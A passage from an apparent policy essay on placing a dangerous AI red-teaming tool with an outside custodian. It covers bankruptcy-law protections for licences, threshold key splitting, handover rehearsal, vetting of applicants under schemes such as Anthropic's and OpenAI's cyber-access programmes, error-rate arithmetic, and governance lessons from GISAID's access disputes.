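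The other problem is section 365(e)(1). Once a bankruptcy case has begun, nobody may terminate or modify an executory contract, or any right or obligation under it, solely because of a clause that depends on the debtor's insolvency, its financial condition or the bankruptcy itself. Lawyers call these *ipso facto* clauses. Contreras describes a company, Codex, that signed a purchase agreement with a computer supplier and soon learned that the supplier had filed for bankruptcy two days after the signing. The agreement counted bankruptcy as a default, so Codex terminated it, but the courts ruled against Codex. The section has exceptions, and such clauses may be valid in other countries, but a US developer should not rely on one to transfer a dangerous tool.

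A trigger that takes effect before any bankruptcy filing, such as reserves falling below six months' costs, avoids section 365(e)(1), which applies only after a bankruptcy case has started. A trustee can still sometimes reverse a gift that a failing company made shortly before bankruptcy, but an earlier transfer reduces that risk.

**A licence granted in advance** has better protection. In 1985, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a licence for a metal-coating process after the licensee, Lubrizol, had paid a significant amount for it. Technology companies protested, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a trustee now rejects a licence to intellectual property, the licensee can choose to keep its rights as they "existed immediately before the case commenced", as long as it keeps paying any royalties. The protection covers supplementary agreements,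 which can include an escrow agreement. The trustee must not interfere with the licensee's contractual right to get the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

A licence and deposit made in advance may be safer than a promise to transfer later, because the custodian already has rights for section 365(n) to preserve and a copy already exists outside the developer's building. With only a promise, the custodian has to persuade a court to create the right and then get the files from a trustee. Meeker recommends the words "hereby grants" for the licence, with a condition that the licensee may use the material only after its release. "Shall grant" is weaker because courts are reluctant to order a party to grant a licence. The release should also depend on something other than bankruptcy, such as the developer ceasing to maintain the tool, so that nobody can attack the release condition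 as an *ipso facto* clause.

Physical possession can also help. In *United States v. Inslaw* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the Justice Department had not broken the automatic stay by continuing to use software it already held when the supplier went bankrupt.

Section 365(n) covers trade secrets and copyrighted works, among other things. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, says that a licence to model weights protected as trade secrets probably qualifies. But the weights are a trade secret only if the developer took reasonable steps to protect them, and a failing company may have dismissed its security staff. The custodian also cannot use the section to make the developer train anyone or supply updates. These are predictions about how courts will treat AI, since Morgan Lewis finds virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets that could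 guide them.

The licence also leaves the developer's own copy in the bankruptcy estate. Baker Donelson expects a licensee's rights to survive a sale of the company's assets, but the buyer would have the tool too. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, state attorneys general and a federal regulator intervened over the sale of its customers' data, using rules that protect personal information. Those rules would not cover a set of attack prompts. A developer that fears such a sale should transfer ownership of the most dangerous parts to the custodian while it is still solvent, and take back a licence for its own use.

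### Splitting the key to the deposit

If one person holds the key to an encrypted deposit, that person can lose the key, sell it or refuse to use it. The developer can instead split the key, as with joint custody, but into five shares, any three of which unlock the deposit. The holders can also act as a check on the trigger by releasing their shares only once they are satisfied that the event has happened.

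Suppose that each holder is available 90% of the time. Release succeeds if three, four or five of them can be reached:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991, or about 99.1%.

Now suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of compromise, through theft, bribery or carelessness. The chance that an attacker gets at least three shares is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

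The same assumptions give very different results for other thresholds.

| Shares needed, out of five | Release succeeds | Attacker gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five shares would lock the custodian out about two times in five, although it looks very secure. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, made a similar choice for its 2025 election. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to read the result. One trustee lost his part, so the society had to void the election. It reran the vote with a rule that any two parts would be enough, which means that two dishonest trustees could now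 collude.

The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently. Adding a 2% chance of a shared failure, such as a break-in at a password service they all use, raises the risk of compromise from 0.12% to about 2.1%. The holders should therefore work for different organisations, preferably in different countries, and store their shares in different ways.

Splitting the key protects the deposit but does not restrict the developer's working copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes going further with AI chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could run the model outside an approved environment until an oversight body granted a key. This would require special hardware from the start, so it would not work for a tool that already exists.

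### The handover, step by step

In a fallback plan, the parties should complete the first five steps below before anything goes wrong. If the custodian may not yet see the more dangerous parts of the tool, they should use a dummy deposit or the less dangerous parts. They can then repeat the transfer and rebuilding with the real tool after the trigger.

1. **Inventory.** The developer lists every file, with its owner, its danger and the other software it needs. The list should include passwords, scoring rubrics and outside services as well as code and weights. Meeker describes a problem that often appears here, which is that a company cannot pass on rights to components it only licenses from others. A gap in the inventory shows when the custodian finds a file that is not on the list, or the program asks for one that is missing.

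2. **Secure transfer.** The developer encrypts the files, sends the key by a separate route, and gives the custodian a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file does. A mismatch shows damage or tampering. Matching checksums do not rule out theft, because a thief can copy a file without altering it, so both parties should also look for unexplained access in their logs.

3. **Rebuilding the tool.** The custodian's staff build the tool from the deposit on a clean machine with no internet connection, without asking the developer for help. They then run a few standard tests and compare the results with the developer's. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* warns that the recipient may need compiling instructions and exact configuration details that exist nowhere in the code. Failure shows as a program that will not start or, less obviously,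 as different scores. AI models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the parties should agree beforehand how much variation is acceptable.

4. **Training.** The developer teaches at least two people to run the tool, recognise dangerous output and shut it down. A trainee should then do all of this while the developer only watches. Training has failed if the custodian still has to telephone the developer for routine work, and nobody may answer after the developer closes.

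5. **Rehearsal.** The parties pretend that the trigger has occurred and time each stage, from the first warning to a working copy in the custodian's hands. ICANN has tried out its emergency system on a discontinued domain ending that had served a single brand, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*, and ICANN's *Common Transition Process Manual* (2022) assigns roles in advance, including an event manager. A rehearsal will reveal key holders who have moved, lost their shares or do not know who may declare the emergency. It needs repeating every year, because people change jobs.

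6. **Deletion.** If the agreement requires it, the developer erases its own copies, but only after the custodian has rebuilt and tested the real tool. The developer should sign a list of every place where it kept a copy, including backups and staff laptops, and let an outsider inspect them.

Nobody can fully confirm the deletion. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls verifiable deletion of AI weights an unsolved problem, because developers train large models across many machines and save numerous intermediate versions. A developer could also extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider. An inspection can find a forgotten backup but not a drive that someone has taken home. A failed deletion may therefore become apparent only when the tool turns up elsewhere, or when the developer reports new results it could not have produced without a copy.

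## Vetting the people who ask to use the tool

Once a custodian has a working copy of the tool, strangers will ask to use it. The custodian has to decide each request in far less time than the developer spent choosing the custodian, and it can rarely inspect an applicant's office. The most detailed proposals for vetting applicants come from biosecurity. AI companies run the largest existing programmes, which let vetted cyber defenders use models with fewer restrictions. In those programmes the developer keeps the model and makes every decision, so they are evidence about vetting users but not about custody.

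### NTI's checks, level by level

Carter adapts the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers, which IBBIS's review committee also uses as a model. The checks are cumulative, so a user who wants more access must pass the easier ones too. The last column refers to NTI's four risk levels for biological AI tools.

| Who may have access | What the custodian checks | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
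| Anyone | Nothing | Level 1, and hosted use at level 2 |
| Identifiable, legitimate users | A working email address or phone number, and a link to a suitable institution or group. An institutional email address, a membership or a reasonable explanation can show the link | The full model at level 2, and hosted use at level 3 |
| Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identity, through a call or government-issued identification. Standing in the field, through publications, conferences or the employer's mission. A training course on misuse, if one exists | The full model at level 3, and hosted use at level 4 |
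| Legitimate users with a specific project | Project plans, through grant papers, signs of institutional oversight, or a colleague who knows the work | The full model at level 4 |

Suppose a doctoral student asks to run a hosted red-teaming system, which the custodian has placed at level 4, against her university's chatbot. The custodian would confirm her university email address, speak to her by video, look up her conference papers and ask why she needs the system. If she wanted a copy of its weights, the custodian would also ask for her grant documents and call her supervisor. It should get the supervisor's number from the university's website, because an impostor could give an accomplice's number.

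These checks are much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. A grant letter shows that a project exists, but the applicant may plan to use the tool for something else. For dangerous orders, DNA suppliers often also ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. An AI custodian could similarly ask for written permission from the owner of the model the applicant wants to attack.

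Carter drew on interviews with people who had run or considered managed access, comments from other experts, and a workshop in September 2025. Nobody has tested the full set of checks, so there is no measure of how many malicious applicants it would stop. A small organisation with high staff turnover could find it hard to keep up even the simple registration for level 2.

### Asking institutions to vouch for users

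"Know your customer" rules require banks to confirm who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes similar rules for biological AI tools, with three layers of protection.

**Institutions vouch for users.** A researcher applies through a university, company or other research body, which confirms the person's identity and the purpose of the work. The host (whoever runs the tool) keeps a list of institutions it trusts and requires more of them for riskier tools. It also refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws. If a researcher misuses the tool, the institution may lose its access.

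**The host screens outputs.** Software compares each new biological sequence with known pathogens and looks for signs of a dangerous function. The host can hold a suspicious result while a person compares it with the user's stated purpose. For example, a sequence resembling an influenza protein makes sense for someone developing a flu vaccine, but it would prompt a closer review if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria.

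**The host monitors behaviour over time.** Several small warnings can together justify a review even if no single output would. Feldman and colleagues require a human decision before the host suspends anyone, and suggest consulting the researcher's institution, which knows the researcher's work better than the host does.

This division of labour would help a custodian with few staff, but a university gains little by sponsoring an outsider and could lose access for all its researchers if that person misbehaves. It therefore has good reason to refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat such a refusal as a sign of risk, so the university's caution could count against the applicant.

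They also propose that hosts share a list of users who have lost access, limited to defined offences such as proven misrepresentation. This would stop an offender from moving to another host, but it would also spread any mistake to every host that uses the list. The proposal leaves review deadlines and appeals to each host, but a shared list needs a common way to remove people from it.

### Matching credentials to outputs

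A vaccine researcher might ask which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise, and an attacker could ask the same question as one step towards a virus that evades immunity. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a filter that reads only the conversation cannot reliably tell the two apart, because the attacker can invent an innocent reason.

Wybitul proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing each category only to users with the right verified credentials. Everyday questions would need no verification. In the first version, high-risk answers would require an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. If the software could not confidently classify an answer, it would let the answer continue but log it for review. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests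 from everyone.

A separate program could do the sorting by reading each answer, but it has to be fast, and a program much less capable than the model may miss things, such as an answer in code. Wybitul instead proposes training a small module inside the model on the risky subject, with a gate that activates the module when an answer requires that knowledge. The gate's activation would trigger the credential check. The training uses gradient routing, a method that can direct what a model learns from chosen examples into one part of the model.

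The separate program is more realistic for a custodian because Wybitul's module requires risk categories during the model's original training, which is over by the time of a handover. A custodian could put a filter around a hosted red-teaming system so that someone with cybersecurity credentials sees attacks related to hacking but not those that extract weapons instructions.

Several parts of these proposals are already in use. Banks and DNA suppliers check customers, and AI companies filter their models' answers. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens, divides the work as Feldman and colleagues suggest. The government runs security checks on individuals and bars some of them, while registered institutions control daily access. But neither Feldman and colleagues nor Wybitul reports a trial of a complete system. Gradient routing has shown promise in smaller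 models, and Wybitul says it still needs testing in large ones.

### How Anthropic vets cyber defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that began in April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not plan to release generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before gaining access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).

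On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its separate Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest tier. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | What Anthropic reviews | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of the security work | No default limit. Individual access covers one person |
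| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | Evidence of professional standing and, for in-house and government teams, confirmation that system owners authorise each test | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and why the Red Team tier is not enough. The US government takes part in the review | Up to 25 |

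Individuals may have to show a physical identity document and take a live selfie. For the Red Team tier, a security firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A custodian could adopt that rule at almost no cost.

Anthropic can also refuse an organisation because of where it operates or whom it serves. In October, Anthropic listed the risk that someone could force an applicant to give them access, and said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A custodian should consider the same risks, since even an honest applicant may be unable to refuse a government demand.

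The company aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

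### How OpenAI vets cyber defenders

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, launched in May 2026 and gained two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue users get fewer refusals from some models. Users need Red access to get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and a further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

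An individual needs a paid account, strong login protection, at least one physical security key and a successful identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Organisations apply separately, describing their work and supplying basic business information. In June, OpenAI said its approval factors include the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That factor could favour well-known firms whose work already reaches many people.

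Individuals can automatically lose OpenAI's approval if they switch off the required login protection or no longer have a suitable key. After fixing the problem, they must repeat the identity check, and OpenAI does not guarantee that they will regain approval. OpenAI's August 2026 terms for organisations let it suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules. A custodian should keep enough of each application to repeat its checks after such a fault, so that users do not have to reapply.

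OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and combines them with other safeguards. Neither company's instructions to applicants give refusal rates or the number of users who later misused a model, so the two programmes show that detailed vetting is practical for a large company, but not how accurate it is.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

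An illustrative case shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a custodian and two of them are malicious. The checks catch 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the other 998. On average:

Correct refusals: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

Wrong refusals: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

Malicious share of all refusals: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 49.9) ≈ 3.5%

The custodian turns away about 50 legitimate applicants to stop roughly two malicious ones. This may still be worthwhile if the tool is dangerous enough. But a refusal is weak evidence that someone is a threat, so the custodian should not report refused applicants to other hosts as suspects.

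All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many applicants are malicious. If 20 applicants were malicious instead of two, they would make up about 27% of refusals. A custodian will not know the true number, because the malicious applicants it admits look like everyone else.

**Appeals** can correct many of the mistakes, but they also give malicious applicants another chance. Suppose everyone refused appeals, and a second reviewer admits 80% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. Wrong refusals fall from about 50 to about 10. The chance that at least one of the two malicious applicants gets in rises from 19% to 34%:

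Without appeals: 1 − 0.90² = 19%

With appeals: 1 − (0.90 × 0.90)² ≈ 34%

The second reviewer should therefore look for new evidence rather than repeat the original checks. If the custodian refused someone for lacking an institutional email address, it would learn more by calling a former colleague of the applicant than by checking the address again. Allowing unlimited attempts is also risky, because a malicious applicant with a 10% chance of success at each independent attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Keeping records of earlier applications reduces this risk because reviewers can compare a new story with the old one.

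Refused applicants can supply better evidence only if they know what was missing. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success]*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted support as saying that verification allowed no retries or appeals.

Support staff also told the user, in the same thread, that they could neither override the result nor explain it. OpenAI's later instructions allow another attempt in some cases, but its support staff still cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. One reason to withhold these details is that they could help someone improve a forged identity. A custodian can compromise by naming the requirement the applicant failed to meet without revealing how it detects forgeries. IBBIS comes closer to this by promising to give reasons and invite a reply.

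**Human review** is most useful for borderline applications. One of Carter's interviewees thought a person should help weigh what applicants submit, instead of leaving the decision to automated checks. A custodian could let software approve the obvious cases and send every proposed refusal to a person. In the example, that person would read about 52 files instead of 1,000.

**Monitoring after approval** matters because vetting will sometimes fail, but it has the same problem with false alarms. The custodian in the example approves about 948 people, of whom 0.2 on average are malicious. Suppose monitoring flags 90% of malicious users and 2% of legitimate ones in a year. About 19 legitimate users would be flagged, and fewer than 1% of all flags would be correct, so if the custodian automatically suspended everyone it flagged, nearly every suspension would be a mistake. The custodian could instead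 hold back a suspicious output while someone asks the user about it, as Feldman and colleagues suggest.

### Applicants without a well-known institution

Checks on affiliation tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter's interviewees worried especially about newer and poorer organisations and about researchers in the Global South. An average error rate can hide this bias. In the example, suppose 100 of the legitimate applicants have no well-known institution and receive 30 of the 50 wrong refusals. The custodian would wrongly refuse 30% of that group but only about 2% of the other legitimate applicants.

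Feldman and colleagues reply that people outside research institutions have little need for tools that could help design a dangerous virus, since they couldn't use the results without a laboratory. This is a fair point about biology, but it doesn't apply to AI, where someone can find a serious jailbreak at home with a laptop. MLCommons drew part of its collection from community submissions. A custodian of an AI red-teaming system that required a university or company address would exclude some of the people most likely to use it well.

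Carter's main remedy is for reviewers to be flexible and accept a reasonable explanation when the usual documents are missing. This helps only if the reviewers have time to read explanations and know enough about the field to judge them. Carter also suggests that platforms use existing communities, such as researchers with the same funder, to confirm who people are. This saves work, but newcomers may have no way into those communities. One foundation in Carter's case studies had so far worked mainly with people it already knew and had felt no need for formal checks.

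Feldman and colleagues propose that an established institution could sponsor an independent researcher or small company. They also suggest that a new vetting body could vouch for small firms for a fee. This might cost less than building a compliance department, but firms would still have to pay to be trusted. A funder could cover the fee for applicants who can't afford it.

A smaller security firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier if it shows that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, names two testers with professional certificates, and provides evidence of recent work. This is a good model for a custodian because it allows different proof of the same skill without lowering the standard. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, regardless of skill.

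Cost is a separate barrier. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised use to nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help such maintainers. Credits do not help an applicant who cannot pass the identity check or lives in a country where the programme is unavailable.

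Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Security firms compete with one another, so a firm that is refused access can lose business as well as see its research slowed. An independent custodian would have less commercial reason to favour particular customers. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent third-party body might eventually be the ideal home for Glasswing's work.

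### Stolen accounts

An attacker who cannot pass the checks can try to take over the account of someone who has. This risk grows with the number of approved people. If each account had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), the arithmetic used for leaked copies would give a team of 25 a 22% chance of at least one theft a year, and a team of 75 a 53% chance. That is a good reason to limit the number of users, as Anthropic does in its higher tiers. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

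Strong login protection makes each account harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical key whose secret cannot be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone does not count. Someone who loses their usual means of signing in can start recovery with a saved code, but must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot bypass these rules, so a thief cannot talk them into a reset. However, a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

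Anthropic also limits how long a stolen API key, a password used by software, remains useful. Organisations in the Defense tier must replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived ones. Applicants attest to many of the required controls themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their honesty. A custodian could ask applicants for a recent outside security test before giving them its most dangerous material.

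### Insiders

An insider has a genuine identity, a real job and probably a believable project, so stronger identity checks will not help much. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to carry out background checks and lets them add only people from the team named in the application. These rules limit who gets access, but they cannot show that someone will stay trustworthy.

Feldman and colleagues admit that no access control fully solves the insider problem. Their monitoring might notice a researcher whose requests drift away from the stated project, but a careful insider could keep requests close to it. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts so that none looks unusual. A custodian should therefore compare activity across a whole organisation as well as within each account.

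A custodian needs records of what people do in order to monitor them, but some users have good reasons not to want records kept. For example, records of a company testing its own systems may reveal flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data, but exempts some organisations. A custodian that grants exemptions should compensate for them, for example by allowing only supervised sessions.

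### Onward sharing

Approved users may also pass the tool's abilities to people nobody has vetted, sometimes innocently, as when a security firm uses the tool for a client. Anthropic's standard approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client a finished report or repair. The client never sends requests to the model or sees its raw output.

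A custodian could apply this rule to a red-teaming system. A consultant could tell a client that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice under pressure, and help fix the problem, without handing over the prompts that produced the advice. Some clients will need the exact prompts to reproduce the problem. The custodian could vet those clients separately and give them only the prompts that concern their own product.

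OpenAI's terms forbid organisations to share their credentials, or to sell or share the capabilities behind them, without written consent. Organisations must also report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If they break the terms and a third party is harmed, they must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, with no limit on their liability unless they are a government body that cannot legally agree to this. This liability gives a large company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but a nonprofit custodian that copied the clause would probably lose some of the small organisations it most wants to admit, because a single claim could bankrupt them.

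## Who controls the tool after the developer steps back

The custodian and the developer may disagree about whether to remove a user, so their agreement should settle in advance whose decision stands. The best-documented dispute over the power to remove users comes from public health, where GISAID, a nonprofit database for sharing virus sequences, has cut off scientists who dispute its reasons for doing so. AI has no comparable case, so applying the lessons to an AI tool involves some guesswork.

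### Assigning each power

An agreement can divide the powers over a tool, such as owning it or destroying it, among different parties. The table shows possible terms for the hypothetical laboratory that hands its red-teaming system to a custodian, including what changes if the laboratory closes.

| Power | Possible term | If the laboratory has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | The laboratory keeps the rights and grants the custodian a licence it cannot cancel at will | A named nonprofit owns the rights |
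| Holding a copy | The custodian keeps one working copy and one encrypted backup, at named sites | No change |
| Using | Approved users run the system on the custodian's machines, for the project in their application | No change |
| Admitting users | The custodian decides after hearing an expert panel | No change |
| Changing | The custodian repairs faults alone and asks the panel before adding new kinds of attack | No change |
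| Sharing onward | The custodian needs the laboratory's written consent | The panel's consent |
| Withdrawing access | The custodian can suspend a user at once but must hold a hearing before a permanent ban | No change |
| Destroying | The laboratory can order it if an outside witness agrees | The panel can order it, with the same witness |

The nonprofit should receive the rights before any bankruptcy, or their buyer could also claim the laboratory's say over sharing and destruction.

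A party can sometimes use one power to get the effect of another. If the laboratory had kept the right to approve changes, it could exclude a user by refusing an update that the user needed. Before signing, the parties should consider how each holder could use its powers in a dispute.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

| Who decides | Main advantage | Who could abuse the power | What happens in a deadlock |
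|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a veto or a right to take the tool back | It knows the tool best, and may donate more readily | The developer, or a company that buys it | The veto wins, or the tool goes back |
| The custodian alone | Quick decisions, and one body to hold responsible | The custodian's managers, or a funder they depend on | The custodian's decision stands unless a court intervenes |
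| A board drawn from several groups | No group can decide alone | Whoever chooses the members | Nothing happens, unless the rules name a default |
| A public authority | Legal powers, and courts that can review its decisions | Ministers and security agencies | A court or minister decides, but several governments acting together may never agree |

A right to take the tool back gives the developer much more power than a veto over single decisions, because it lets the developer end the whole arrangement. A custodian that could lose the tool this way has little reason to hire specialists or risk offending the developer. The developer can reasonably insist on getting the tool back after a serious breach, such as a concealed theft, if an outsider confirms it, but not over a disagreement about one user.

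A developer with a veto can also cause a deadlock by never answering. For routine matters, the agreement can treat silence as consent after a stated number of days. Silence should count as refusal for anything irreversible, such as sending out a copy of the tool.

If the custodian decides alone, disputes end quickly, but a user it wrongly excludes may have no remedy short of a lawsuit. A board is meant to prevent this, and its voting rule matters as much as its membership. Suppose a board has seven members: two chosen by the developer, two by users, two by companies whose products the tool tests, and an independent chair. If admitting someone takes five votes, any three members can keep an applicant out, so the companies' members would need only one ally to exclude a researcher who had embarrassed them. With a simple majority of four, they would need two allies. If a member with a conflict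 of interest stands aside, the remaining six can tie, so the rules also need a default outcome.

A public authority can investigate and punish in ways that no contract allows. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes part of such a system for the United States. Congress would appoint a government coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to agencies and companies that could respond. The proposal does not give the coordinator the job of deciding who may use a tool.

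### How GISAID became a gatekeeper

GISAID launched in 2008, when countries and scientists had become reluctant to share influenza data during outbreaks. In public archives, anyone could download sequences anonymously and publish results without crediting the laboratory that did the work. According to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*, Peter Bogner led an eighteen-month effort to draft different terms, in consultation with health authorities, flu researchers and companies. Under these terms, contributors keep their rights in the data. Users must identify themselves and credit the laboratories, and they may share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms.

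GISAID's rules mainly protect contributors, whereas a custodian of working attacks would restrict access to prevent harm. But GISAID has many of the powers such a custodian would need, since it admits users, audits them and can cut them off. It calls itself the custodian of the data, "not its owner", according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

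More than 500 scientists signed a letter during the pandemic asking for fully open sharing of coronavirus sequences. In *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*, Sebastian Maurer-Stroh, a bioinformatician who works with the GISAID database, replied that many laboratories had contributed precisely because its agreement restricts resharing. GISAID's *222 Countries SARS CoV 2 data sharing* (2026) gives some support to this, reporting that as of January 2026 the average country had shared 90% of its Covid-19 virus sequences only through GISAID. This also shows how much power GISAID has, because people it excludes often cannot get the data elsewhere.

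### The complaints of 2023 and GISAID's reforms

People have fought over control of the database almost since it began. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* described an early legal battle between the database's co-creators. In March 2021, *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reported users' complaints.

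In March 2023, GISAID suspended scientists who had used data linked to a manuscript by China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention in a report on the origin of Covid-19. Its email to them (GISAID, 2023) cited complaints that they had broken its access agreement. GISAID restored their access about a day after the suspension, once they had replied, and called this a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). That wording does not make clear whether GISAID had found the complaints to be wrong.

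The journal *Science* published an investigation the following month. According to the South China Morning Post's account of it, a team at Scripps Research lost its data feed for about a week after publishing a paper that contradicted GISAID's claim to have shared the first coronavirus genomes. A GISAID representative had sent a colleague of the team a message that included the words "I warned you". GISAID blamed a technical fault for the interruption and denied ever retaliating against anyone. Some researchers also suspected that the representative was Bogner using another name, which Bogner denied. Whether or not they were right, users cannot easily challenge a decision when they do not know who is making it.

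GISAID conceded in April 2023 that its governance had not kept pace with its growth, and in May it promised to make a fair appeals process a priority. It now has a Compliance Board of three senior professionals, which it says originated in 2022. According to GISAID's *Governance & Expertise*, the board reviews major agreements on funding and operations. The document also lets the board take up possible misuse of data case by case, at its own discretion, so an excluded user is not guaranteed a hearing.

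GISAID also has a Scientific Advisory Council of well-known virologists and public health officials, but under its terms of reference the council only gives advice, and its deliberations are confidential. GISAID's Secretariat confirms the three people who choose the members, confirms the council's two vice-chairs, and appoints the officer who takes the minutes. A developer who wants an independent board should check the board's rules for this kind of influence, because a list of distinguished members doesn't reveal it.

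### The data feeds that GISAID ended

On 1 October 2025, GISAID stopped updating a file of coronavirus sequences that it had supplied since early 2020 to Trevor Bedford of Nextstrain, a website that shows how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher (2025) report in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that GISAID said it stopped because its resources were limited and too few people were downloading a package of regional data that Nextstrain prepared for GISAID's site. GISAID counted 79 users in seven months. In a published exchange with GISAID, Bedford and Neher replied that more than 36,000 people had visited Nextstrain's public dashboard in the same period.

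GISAID replied that Bedford had lost a special feed, not his ordinary access, and that such feeds are a privilege. It offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and send back the results. Bedford and Neher thought this was unworkable because they revise the software continuously, but they were open to GISAID publishing its own results on a separate page. GISAID says the developer accepted its offer and never followed up.

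The two sides also disagree about what the feed was for, and Nextstrain has the better evidence on this point. In a letter it later published, *Individual Four redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), GISAID said it had authorised the feed only for updating the package. But according to the emails that Bedford and Neher released, the feed began in January 2020 and the package in May. In its reply to them, GISAID also mentions a diagram of the virus's family tree that it had agreed to support that January.

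GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) describes three more terminated feeds. GISAID says that other people had obtained one scientist's login, and that the developer of a second feed kept downloading data while leaving a dashboard out of date. It says the third feed supplied a dashboard that let people, some of them anonymous, obtain details of more than 17 million viruses. If these accounts are accurate, GISAID had good grounds to act, at least on the shared login and the open dashboard.

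GISAID's procedure is harder to defend. In the case of the shared login, it halted the feed without notice about a year before sending the termination letter of 3 January 2026. In the case of the outdated dashboard, the Compliance Board heard an appeal and upheld the termination, but GISAID says members of this three-person board had also guided the audits. One of the three, Jörg Paura, once sat on the board of the association in whose name GISAID sends its termination letters, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Virus Sharing Key Against Next Flu Pandemic*. The appeal may still have been fair, but the people who lost their feeds have little reason to believe that it was.

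By February 2026, Nextstrain had given up on GISAID's data feed. Bedford and Neher (2026) report in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that they now rely on open databases, which have less data from many countries. They and members of three other projects have answered GISAID jointly. GISAID has kept its rules, and argued in talks at the World Health Organization (WHO) that registering users protects contributors and helps keep falsified sequences out (GISAID, 2026).

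### The clauses that settle control

Ownership alone gives a developer little say over daily access. GISAID's contributors, for example, own their data, but GISAID decides whom to suspend. If the developer wants to be consulted before the custodian admits certain users, the licence has to require this and specify what happens if the developer objects.

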